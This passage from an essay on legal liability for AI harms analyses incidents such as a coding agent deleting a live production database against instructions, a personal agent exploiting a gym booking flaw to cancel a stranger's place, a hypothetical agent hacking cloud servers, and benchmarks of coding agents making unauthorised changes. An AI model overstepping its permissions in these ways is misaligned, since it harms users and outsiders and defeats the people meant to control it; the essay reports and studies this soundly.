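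PocketOS had some warning. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane calls this fact "buried". The risk from agents was also public knowledge. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions.

For PocketOS alone, a nightly backup was cheaper than anything Anthropic or Cursor could have done. The comparison changes if we count Railway's other customers. Suppose 5,000 of them need good backups, which cost each firm $200 a year in fees and working time, or $1 million a year in total. If the delay cost Railway $50,000 to build, it would prevent this particular harm for far less, and it would also protect customers who never read the documentation.

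Customers still need backups even with the delay. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later forum thread, a customer had erased the contents of a database but not the volume that held it. Railway's new delay didn't apply, because a host can delay only the deletions it recognises, and the customer learned that Railway couldn't recover the data without a backup.

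### Cursor: confirmation before irreversible steps

Cursor could have made its agent stop and ask before doing anything that cannot be undone. It would build this once for all its users, though they would be interrupted more often. According to Crane, Cursor already advertised "Destructive Guardrails", and in December 2025 one of its staff had acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. So Cursor knew about the risk and knew that its protection could fail. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. If it had, it had turned off a precaution that could have prevented the deletion.

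Many users approve an agent's actions without careful review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 agent users how they handle such requests. Only three read them carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is tiny, but together the two findings suggest that approvals become less reliable as a tool asks for them more often.

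*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests keeping the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. To do that, Cursor would have to know which actions those are. The PocketOS command was a web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identification number. Cursor's software could have flagged the word, and an attentive engineer would probably have refused permission. But nothing in the command showed that the volume held live data, whereas Railway, the host, could look up what was using it. The same study points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. PocketOS's agent did much the same when the login failed, so a refusal might only have delayed the damage, while a limit enforced by the host doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

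### Anthropic: training against destructive actions

Anthropic could have trained the model not to change or delete anything it hadn't been asked to. The cost is hard to estimate, but this precaution applies most widely, because it works in every tool that runs the model and on every system the agent can access. It matters most where no hosting provider can delay a deletion, such as on a user's own laptop.

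Two experiments from May 2026 measure how often coding agents overstep on harmless tasks. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 tasks with traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of the company's login details. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. The researchers counted a run as "overeager" if the agent made an unauthorised change or read sensitive files without permission. They ran the tasks about 7,500 times, with the tools' permission checks disabled.

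*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then looked for tasks that would provoke more of this behaviour. Its software steered the runs towards the kinds of task on which each agent had already failed, and added small nudges to the instructions. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The everyday rate is probably lower, because these runs were designed to provoke the behaviour. The count also includes any added or deleted file, even if the user would have accepted the change.

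Both teams tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same four coding tools:

| Tool running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overstepped in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Overstepped in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands ranks best in one experiment and worst in the other, so the results don't show which tool is safest. In both experiments, though, the tool matters more than the model. In *SNARE*, the tool accounts for 56% of the variation and the model for 21%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two. This is evidence against treating side effects as the model developer's problem alone.

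The model still makes a large difference. Within Claude Code, *SNARE* measured a rate of 23.2% with the model MiniMax-M2 and 5.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, and neither experiment compares one model before and after safety training. But if changing the model can cut the rate by three quarters, a developer can probably lower it a good deal by working on it. A careful agent can also be useful. In the first experiment, OpenHands was the most careful tool and completed the most tasks, 75% against 70% for Claude Code, although the figures for OpenHands leave out runs that timed out.

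Clear instructions also help, but less reliably. On 76 selected tasks, telling the agent what it was allowed to touch reduced Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 15.8% to 3.9%. With another model, the effect shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks. By Crane's account, PocketOS had such rules and the agent broke them.

Anthropic must have known about the risk, given the publicity around Replit. The problem also continued after Claude Opus 4.6. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September an agent in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. These two anecdotes show that companies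 still need backups when they use the newest model, but not whether such accidents have become rarer per task.

### Is the developer generally the least-cost avoider?

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks so. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he argues that developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost over all their customers through their prices. Like Gabison and Xian, he adds that users can rarely find or repair a fault themselves.

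The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came to the opposite conclusion about securities law when it criticised the FAIRR Act. This US Senate bill would make AI providers liable when someone uses their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Cato argues that a brokerage using a general-purpose model can prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer, because it already has a compliance department. Cato thinks even an amateur investor can usually do so more cheaply, because legal advice on one known transaction costs less than a programme to guard against every violation that any user might commit.

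The two arguments concern different precautions. Preventing a securities violation takes knowledge of the customer's own business, which the customer has and the developer would have to acquire again for each customer. Herbosch has in mind a better model, which the developer can make once for everyone. PocketOS needed both. Anthropic could address the deletion in training, because an agent doesn't have to understand car rental to leave alone a volume that nobody asked it to delete. Only PocketOS could know that an old key was in one of its files. A court that asked which *party* was the least-cost avoider would have to ignore one of these precautions, and it could easily overlook Railway, which had the cheapest fix of all but appears in neither argument.

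The precautions also overlap, as they did in the heating example. If Railway had delayed deletions by 48 hours, PocketOS could have undone this one, and better training would have added little protection for the database. Training would still have protected files that no host protects. Anthropic's incentive to train its models should therefore depend on the harm they cause across all users, rather than on a single case at a host that lacked a safeguard.

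Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes an exception to his rule for people who choose to rely on an AI system, as opposed to those who have no say, such as a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using one. He thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer responsible when a doctor uses a diagnostic tool whose error rate she knows, or when a man replaces his lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. The threat of liability can easily make such users more careful. Their responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision, which gives developers a reason to inform them.

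PocketOS falls in between. It chose the agent, it employed people who understand software, and similar accidents had been in the news. But it had seen Cursor advertise protection against this kind of damage, and Crane told ABC News that he thought "we were protected". An informed choice requires accurate information about both the danger and the safeguards. On Herbosch's principle, PocketOS should bear the part of the loss that ordinary backups would have prevented, and Cursor's advertising should count against Cursor. The rental firms and the people waiting for their cars had not chosen to rely on an agent, so PocketOS's choice doesn't justify denying them compensation.

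Proving that better training would have saved the database is harder. Herbosch proposes borrowing a rule from medical malpractice law. When careful treatment would have helped only some patients, a court can award a patient's full loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it. If reasonable training would have made such a deletion 75% less likely, a careless developer would pay 75% of the damages. Benchmarks like those above could provide the percentage, but OpenHands' two results show how much it would depend on the choice of test.

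### What the contracts leave of these claims

A court would look at the contracts before considering any of this. Software companies usually supply their products to business customers "as is", exclude claims for lost data and lost profits, and cap other claims at the fees the customer paid over some period, often a year. Under a one-year cap, a firm paying $40 a month could recover at most $480.

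A liability cap weakens the incentive to take precautions, just as a lack of money does. Suppose a tool has a one in a thousand chance each year of destroying data worth $100,000 to the customer. The expected harm is $100 a year, but with a $480 cap the provider expects to pay only 48 cents. Liability then gives it no reason to spend even a dollar a year per customer on prevention.

There is still a reasonable case for caps. Providers can't quantify such risks, as Gabison and Xian point out, while the customer knows what its database is worth, and a cap gives it a reason to keep backups or buy insurance. But this only works for precautions the customer can take, and the customer can't see or repair a missing delay in an API or a badly trained model.

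A firm like PocketOS would find it hard to bargain for better terms. A bank that spends millions on software can have its lawyers negotiate a higher liability cap, but an hour of a lawyer's time may cost more than a year of a small subscription. The customer would also have to know what to ask for, and Crane learned how powerful his token was only after the agent had used it. PocketOS may not even have had a contract with Anthropic to negotiate, because a Cursor customer doesn't necessarily have one with the company behind the model. Gabison and Xian's case for dividing the risk by contract is much stronger for two large companies than for a small firm that clicks "accept". Courts will often enforce clauses that limit liability between businesses unless a statute forbids them, as some American bills would.

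Railway's customers couldn't count on its help with recovery either. When a customer named shkumbin asked for a deleted project back in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway's automated support replied that it does not restore data that users have deleted. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the discovery and still had no firm answer 30 hours later. The data came back after he published his long post, which reached 6.8 million views within days, more attention than most small firms can expect.

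The rental firms and their customers never agreed to Cursor's, Railway's or Anthropic's terms, so the liability caps in those terms don't bind them. But lost bookings and time are purely economic losses, so the economic-loss rule would block most of their negligence claims. Cato notes that product liability in most of the United States excludes such losses too.

Railway improved its safeguards within days, without waiting for a court. Its customers had just seen a database deleted, and they can move to another host. They can also check whether a host delays deletions. It is much harder to check how a developer trains its model, so bad publicity is less likely to make developers spend more on training.

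## A personal agent takes another customer's place in a fitness class: should the user pay?

PocketOS had chosen the agent that deleted its database, but in April 2026 an agent in Melbourne harmed someone who had never dealt with it. Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company, wanted a place in a pilates class that was often full, and he left the booking to his personal agent. The agent broke into the gym's booking system and removed a stranger from the waiting list.

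### The incident

Bird described what happened on his blog at the time, but the story became widely known only when ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it on 10 August. The Cypriot news site SigmaLive republished a detailed BBC account as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. Bird was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people send tasks to an AI model through WhatsApp. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which PocketOS's agent also ran on. It had already managed his email and calendar and booked restaurants for him.

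Bird first asked the agent for a booking, and it told him that it had got round the system's rules and booked him into classes months in advance. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class. The agent found a flaw that let one customer cancel another's reservation and used it on the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't, so he had it write a security report and alert the gym's owners.

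Reports differ on what the stranger lost. One Axios article reports that the agent bumped the stranger from the class, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the stranger lost a place on the waiting list. The agent's message to Bird, which ABC quoted, fits the second version. In that version, the stranger may have missed the class as a result, but only if a place would have come free.

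Almost all of this comes from Bird's account and from what the agent told him, and models sometimes misreport their own actions. Bird declined to give the BBC an interview and has deleted the blog post without explaining why. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, published advice the day after ABC's report, but that advice relies on ABC's report for the facts (ASD, 2026).

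Bird set the task and gave the agent its tools and permissions, so he was both the user and the deployer. The developers were Anthropic, which trained the model, and the makers of OpenClaw. The gym had a contract with Bird, but the stranger had no contract with him or with either developer and was therefore an outsider.

### What the user chose and what he could see

Bird wanted the place, and only he gained from the agent's method, since it made no difference to Anthropic whether he was third or fourth in line. If users keep such gains and pay for none of the harm, they have little reason to tell their agents to respect other people. Moving up a waiting list also tends to move somebody else down, so a user who asks for it can expect a stranger to be worse off.

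An American court has treated the user of an AI agent, not the agent's provider, as the party accessing a website. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) describes the ruling, made on appeal in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for customers. But the ruling was preliminary and covered one claim about computer access, which is a different question from who could have prevented an accident.

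The main objection to making users pay is that they often can't foresee how an agent will carry out a request. A human assistant asked to move someone up a waiting list would probably phone the gym. Bird said he never intended to cancel anyone's spot, and he learned only afterwards how the agent had done it. A user in that position can switch agents or stop using them, but can't do much about the particular harm.

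This defence works better for Bird's first request than for his second. When he made the first, he had seen the agent book restaurants without trouble, but by the second it had told him that it had bypassed the gym's limits. Somebody who works with AI should then have seen the danger in sending it to deal with a queue of other customers. He could have added "don't touch anyone else's booking". PocketOS's agent broke similar instructions, so this one might have failed too, but it was worth the few seconds it would have taken to type. A court applying negligence could reasonably find Bird careless in making the second request, which is the one that harmed the stranger.

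ASD recommends that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is unlikely to have stopped Bird, since booking a pilates class seems harmless. ASD also recommends, more usefully, that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly when it deals with other companies' services or other users. A request to approve cancelling another customer's reservation would have given Bird a real choice. But users may not read such requests carefully, as most people in the small study described earlier did not.

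Users can also protect their surroundings instead of supervising the agent. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) treated the person and the agent as a team with separate aims. The agent pursues its task, and the person makes small changes to the surroundings that reduce side effects without preventing the agent from finishing. For the robot that knocks over a vase, the person would move the vase. The researchers ran experiments with human subjects to test people's willingness to make such changes, and they also tested the method and found that it could reduce side effects.

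The approach suits a home better than the internet. Bird could not change the gym's software. Only the gym or its software supplier could make it check who was cancelling a reservation, and that check would have protected every customer from dishonest people as well as from agents. The experiments are therefore early evidence of what users will do to protect their own property, but little evidence of how much care they will take of other people's.

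Liability would have had little effect on a loss this small anyway. If the class cost $30, no one would go to court over it, and negligence law rarely covers a lost booking. The stranger may not know what happened. The public knows because Bird wrote about it, and a rule that made users pay would give the next user a reason to keep quiet. More simply, the gym can suspend a member or charge him a fee under its membership terms.

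### When users can pay, and when the maker should cover the rest

If the loss is larger, the user may not be able to pay for it. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, modelled a product whose buyers may injure third parties while using it. The maker decides how safe the product is, and the buyer decides how carefully to use it. They found that if buyers can pay for all the harm they do, the buyers alone should be liable. Buyers then take care and will pay more for a safer product, which gives the maker a reason to build one. If buyers can't pay in full, they should pay what they can and the maker should pay the rest, which Hay and Spier call residual manufacturer liability.

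In an invented example, a personal agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of doing $50,000 of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $50 a year. The developer can halve the risk through training that costs $8 per user per year. The user can also halve it by setting the agent to ask before it touches other people's accounts, which costs $2 a year in time. With both precautions, the expected harm falls to $12.50. Adding the $10 cost of the precautions brings the total to $22.50, the lowest possible.

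| Who is liable | Total cost if users can pay $50,000 | Total cost if users can pay only $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User only | $22.50 | $27 |
| Developer only | $33 | $33 |
| User first, developer for the rest | $22.50 | $22.50 |

If only the developer is liable, it gives the model the better training, but users have no reason to change the setting. If only users are liable and they can pay no more than $10,000, they change the setting but won't buy the better training. That training would cost them $8 and save them $2.50, because they would never have had to pay for most of the harm it prevents.

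Under the residual rule, the developer owes the other $40,000. Training now saves the developer $10 a year per user, more than its $8 cost. The user still has $10,000 at stake, so the setting saves him $2.50 and is still worth paying $2 for. The rule deals with the judgment-proof problem without removing the user's own reason to be careful.

Hay and Spier also found cases in which the residual rule does worse. A developer that charges everyone the same price spreads the unpaid damages over all its customers. If the people who value the agent most are the most likely to do harm with it, they pay too little, and careful people who would use it only occasionally pay too much. Differences in wealth between users can also distort how safe the developer makes the agent. In both situations, it may be better to hold only the users liable, even though some victims will not be fully compensated.

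Almost any user can afford to pay for a place on a waiting list, so under the model Bird would be liable and the developers would not. But as with the heating agent, buyers who can't recognise a safer agent won't pay extra for one, and the total in the example is then $27 even when every user is rich. The residual rule doesn't help here, because a developer whose customers can pay in full never owes anything. Since buyers lack information rather than money, the solution is either independent safety ratings they can understand or some liability placed directly on the developer.

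The developer can also take this precaution for users by turning on the approval setting by default. Users then become less safe only if they turn it off, and a court can easily see whether they did.

### Separating the user's plan from the agent's

Under Yao's approach, courts would ask what the user and the agent had planned together and where the agent departed from that plan, rather than who has money or information. Yao takes this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through plans that guide and limit what a person does later. Yao applies it to agents because people treat an agent as if it shared their plan, and so they delegate more and check less. Yao does not think that software has intentions in Bratman's sense.

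The framework sorts human dealings with AI into three types and matches each to existing law:

- In *pure tool use*, the person controls every step, as with a calculator or a text editor. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool has a defect or lacks a warning, and otherwise the person answers for what they do with it.
- In *collaborative planning*, the person and the AI divide the work. When the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, Yao compares them to a client and an independent contractor. Clients generally don't pay for a contractor's wrongs unless they controlled how the contractor worked. When the AI advises and the person carries out the advice, the law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation is a closer match.
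- In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes steps without checking with the user. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves the job to do something of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic". The employer doesn't have to pay for a frolic. A human employee would then be liable himself, but software can't pay, so Yao adds strict product liability, which falls on the companies that made it.

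*Mata v. Avianca* is Yao's example of a person following an AI. Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and defended the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. They had the training to check the citations and a duty to do so, which makes this an easy case for holding the user responsible.

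Agents that choose their own steps are harder to classify. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent in a setup like Bird's had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, answer comments and write a blog, and reportedly didn't review the post. Yao classifies each stage separately. Setting the agent to work was collaborative planning, since the operator chose the goal and the means of communication. Publishing an attack that no one had requested or reviewed looks more like drift.

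In Bird's second request, too, he set the goal of moving up the list, and the agent chose the cancellation without consulting him. On this reading the agent drifted, and the developers should pay. But the agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos didn't consult its user either, and Yao uses it as the main example of collaborative planning. He recognises that the scope of a user's permission can often be argued both ways. Sorting cases into drift and collaborative planning therefore doesn't settle who should pay in the hard ones, because a judge must first decide what the user had authorised.

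They could also reward vague instructions. The less a user says about how to do a task, the more easily he can argue that a harmful step wasn't part of his plan. An operator who gives an agent a blog and a vague goal might then pay less than one who writes careful instructions. A court can avoid this by treating vague instructions as careless, at least where the user knew that the agent could affect other people.

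Yao's most useful suggestion is to make the interaction log the main evidence. In the Melbourne case, the messages show that Bird made another request after the agent disclosed that it had bypassed one rule. A court could hold him to a higher standard of care from the disclosure onward without examining the model. The log would also show whether the developers had built the agent to check with the user before affecting someone else.

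### A user who did take care

Three months before Bird's story became public, more than 20 lawyers in Singapore discussed a very similar case. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had brought them together from private practice, universities, government and industry. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records where they agreed and disagreed, but does not recommend a policy.

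In their hypothetical case, Alice subscribes to a computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen as a person would. She always tells it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One evening she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers to get them. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the hack was a high-impact action, but that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

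The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and her instructions met it. She could also have watched the agent work, but the group thought constant monitoring could be a large burden, and a person who has to stay up until midnight to watch an agent book a class could book it herself. Better instructions would probably not have helped. The agent's reasoning suggests that it disregarded the instruction it had, although such reasoning does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its decision.

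The group disagreed about foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the *type* of harm, and exactly how it happened matters much less. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it doesn't foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts. On this reasoning, Bird could foresee that a stranger would lose a place in the queue, so it doesn't help him that he didn't foresee a hack. Alice could hardly have foreseen identity theft. Some members replied that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. Others found this too broad to be useful unless a court first defines the type of harm.

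The group accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. Under negligence, the cloud company and its customers would then bear their own losses. Even if somebody had been careless, the victims would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it or Alice's instructions. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. It seems reasonable to do the same when an agent hacks a server to book a class, but a judge still wouldn't know which of the companies behind the agent was at fault.

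Strict liability would spare victims that search. In one version the group considered, victims could claim from any of several companies, such as the model's developer and the company that built the agent. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each controlled. Some members worried that this would weaken users' reasons to use agents responsibly, and objected that it would treat companies that invest in testing the same as those that don't.

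The second objection is weak because a strictly liable company that tests its agents well has fewer accidents to pay for, and so gains from its care. The worry about users is sounder, but how much it matters depends on what users can do. Alice had no easy precaution left, so making her pay would not have made her more careful, though it might have persuaded her to choose another agent or do without one. Bird, however, had received a warning and could easily have taken a precaution.

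A rule can treat these two users differently by having the companies compensate the victim first and then recover a limited sum from a user who had switched off approvals, ignored a warning or given reckless instructions. Alice would owe nothing, while Bird would owe enough to make him add a sentence to his instructions next time. The developers would still have a reason to train their models not to interfere with other people's bookings.

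The terms of service in the hypothetical case instead leave Alice responsible for everything the agent does, including actions she could not have expected. The group feared that each company in the chain would pass the risk on this way until the user bore all of it. Such terms can't stop the cloud company from suing, because it never agreed to them. But the agent's maker could use them to make Alice pay, even though she has the fewest ways to prevent another hack and is unlikely to have the money.

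## Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software: when the deploying business answers for the system

A business that deploys an AI system for its customers has more control over it than a user like Alice. The business decides what the system is for and can test it beforehand. In the best-known case so far, Air Canada had to pay for a wrong answer from its chatbot.

### Air Canada's chatbot

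In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims made after travel.

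Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia without a lawyer. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

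Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation. A business is liable for this when it carelessly gives wrong information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The loss was purely financial, but an airline and its passenger have a close enough relationship for such a claim.

The tribunal formally applied negligence law. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and the tribunal never examined how the airline had tested it. The tribunal inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation. This comes close to strict liability for a deployer that keeps no records of its precautions.

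The tribunal was right to hold Air Canada liable. Only the airline knew its refund rules, and it could correct the chatbot once for all its passengers. Whoever built the underlying software could hardly have known the answer was wrong.

The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. That compensated Moffatt. But if a chatbot misled 1,000 passengers in this way and only ten of them sued, the airline would pay about C$8,000 for C$650,000 of harm.

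### Google's search summaries

In Germany, Google also argued that people could check what its AI told them. A regional court in Munich rejected this defence on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary answered yes and described invented phone calls and subscription traps. It had confused the publishers with other businesses, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

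Google argued that users knew not to trust AI blindly and could follow the links. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts treat newspaper headlines the same way, because some people read only the headline. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

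The court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. This also makes economic sense, because Google can check a summary against its sources once, while thousands of readers would each have to repeat the work. The publishers could do even less, because they had no control over the summary and the linked websites had not made the false statements. Google was both developer and deployer, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies.

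The publishers won an interim injunction but no damages. Google must stop making the listed statements or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The injunction did not depend on fault, but it gives Google more reason to correct errors that victims report than to prevent errors.

German courts may not settle on this view. Google was set to appeal the Munich judgment, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Days after the judgment, a Berlin court took a different approach in a trademark case, which Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares with the Munich one. The Berlin judges thought users understand such summaries as information from other websites, and that the search company provides only the technical framework.

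### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same answer by phone, few people would have doubted that the airline was vicariously liable, even if it had chosen and supervised the employee carefully. One reason for this rule is that employees often can't afford the damages. The employer also decides whom to hire, how to train them and when to dismiss them. It profits from the work, and if it also pays for the accidents, its prices reflect the full cost of the service.

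The argument about money is stronger for AI agents, because an agent has no money and the victim can't sue it. The argument about profits applies unchanged. The argument about control is harder to apply. An employer's liability makes employees more careful partly because they fear losing their jobs, and an agent has no job to lose. A business that replaces an agent with another copy of the same model gets the same behaviour.

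In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt analyses this as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when they know more than you do and you can't watch everything they do. The usual remedies are rewards, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't follow.

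His argument does not count against making deployers liable, since a deployer can respond to incentives even if its agent can't, by restricting the agent, supervising it or no longer using it. But an employer also trains its staff, whereas the developer, not the deployer, does most of an agent's training. Vicarious liability for the deployer therefore affects alignment effort only indirectly, when deployers switch to a better model or make the developer share the cost.

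Yao would extend the exception for an employee's "frolic" to agents that drift from their task. The exception is reasonable for employees because they have private lives that an employer can't control. An agent has no private life, so its deployer has a weaker claim to the exception.

### Workday: a claim against the software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

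His case depends on an older meaning of "agent", a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. American employment discrimination statutes cover employers and also their agents. Mobley argues that Workday itself, not its software, is the employers' agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let this argument proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

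The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. Her ruling adds a defendant, but employers still can't escape liability by delegating hiring, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* notes.

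In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants across the country to join the age claim. FMG Law reports that a ruling in June 2026 let disability claims continue on the theory that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of illness. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked the judge to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

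Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the features. Chang answers that, under agency law, the question is who has been given the power to decide. If the software rejects people before anyone reads their applications, its vendor is the employer's agent. If it only makes recommendations, the vendor is an agent when recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not when recruiters treat them as one consideration among several.

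This test follows the case law but creates odd incentives. The vendor's liability depends on how attentive its customers' recruiters are, which the vendor can only partly influence. Chang also excludes developers that publish a model's weights for employers to run themselves, because the employers have delegated nothing to them. A developer could then avoid liability by changing how it distributes a model, without making the model fairer or safer.

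### What a deployer can control and what it cannot see

Deployers can still take useful precautions. Air Canada could have limited its chatbot to quoting the official policy page, or had it pass refund questions to staff. An employer can forbid automatic rejections and have a recruiter read a random sample of the applications the software ranked lowest. Before buying, it can ask vendors for test results and try several products on old applications.

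But the deploying business can't inspect the training data or the vendor's secret decision rules, and it may not notice when an update changes them. It also sees only its own cases. Suppose a program recommends 50% of younger applicants and 45% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 40 applicants in each group would expect 20 and 18 recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance. A vendor with 10,000 in each group would expect 5,000 and 4,500, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Workday has more than 11,500 customers and, Chang notes, disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. If Workday records the relevant characteristics, it can find patterns that almost none of its customers could detect.

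The same applies to rare side effects, such as an accident that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

### A model of supervision and liability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a case in which a developer's effort is hidden and a human can check the AI's work. The developer chooses how much to spend on accuracy and what price to charge. The human decides whether to buy the system, check its advice, and take an action that could harm other people. An accident damages the human's reputation, regardless of who pays the compensation.

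A hypothetical renovation firm earns $4,000 for each wall it removes from a flat. Three walls in ten support the flat next door, and removing one of those does $20,000 of damage to the neighbours and costs the firm $4,000 in reputation. These proportions come from an illustration by De Chiara and colleagues. Without advice, the firm would leave every wall alone.

An AI system advises whether a wall is safe to remove. With probability *p* its advice has a sound basis and is correct. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. At *p* = 60%, it is right 80% of the time. If the firm always follows the advice, the average net benefit per wall is

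0.7 × 0.8 × $4,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $1,040.

The first term is the income from safe walls. The second is the loss from supporting walls, which is $24,000 in damage and lost reputation, less the $4,000 fee. The firm can also pay an engineer $200 to check each favourable answer. The engineer spots 80% of the baseless answers, and in those cases the firm leaves the wall alone. Checking raises the net benefit to $1,428.

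If the firm is liable, it pays for the check. But it can't see how accurate the system is and won't pay extra for hidden improvements, so the developer makes none. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to improve the system, but the firm stops checking. The outcome then depends on how much better the developer can make it:

| Who is liable | Developer's spending per wall | *p* | Does the firm check? | Chance of damage per wall | Net benefit per wall |
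|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $0 | 60% | Yes | 1.2% | $1,428 |
| Developer | $100 | 70% | No | 4.5% | $1,380 |
| Developer | $300 | 90% | No | 1.5% | $2,060 |

If $100 buys only a small improvement, it is better to make the firm liable. If $300 buys a large one, it is better to make the developer liable. The developer's liability then leads to slightly more damage than when the firm checks, but the firm also removes many more walls that are safe to remove.

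De Chiara and colleagues prove that making the human liable can be better only if checking is worth its cost and the existing technology is neither very bad nor very good. With the numbers above, the firm would check only if *p* lay between about 14% and 89%. Once the technology is good enough, developer liability is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

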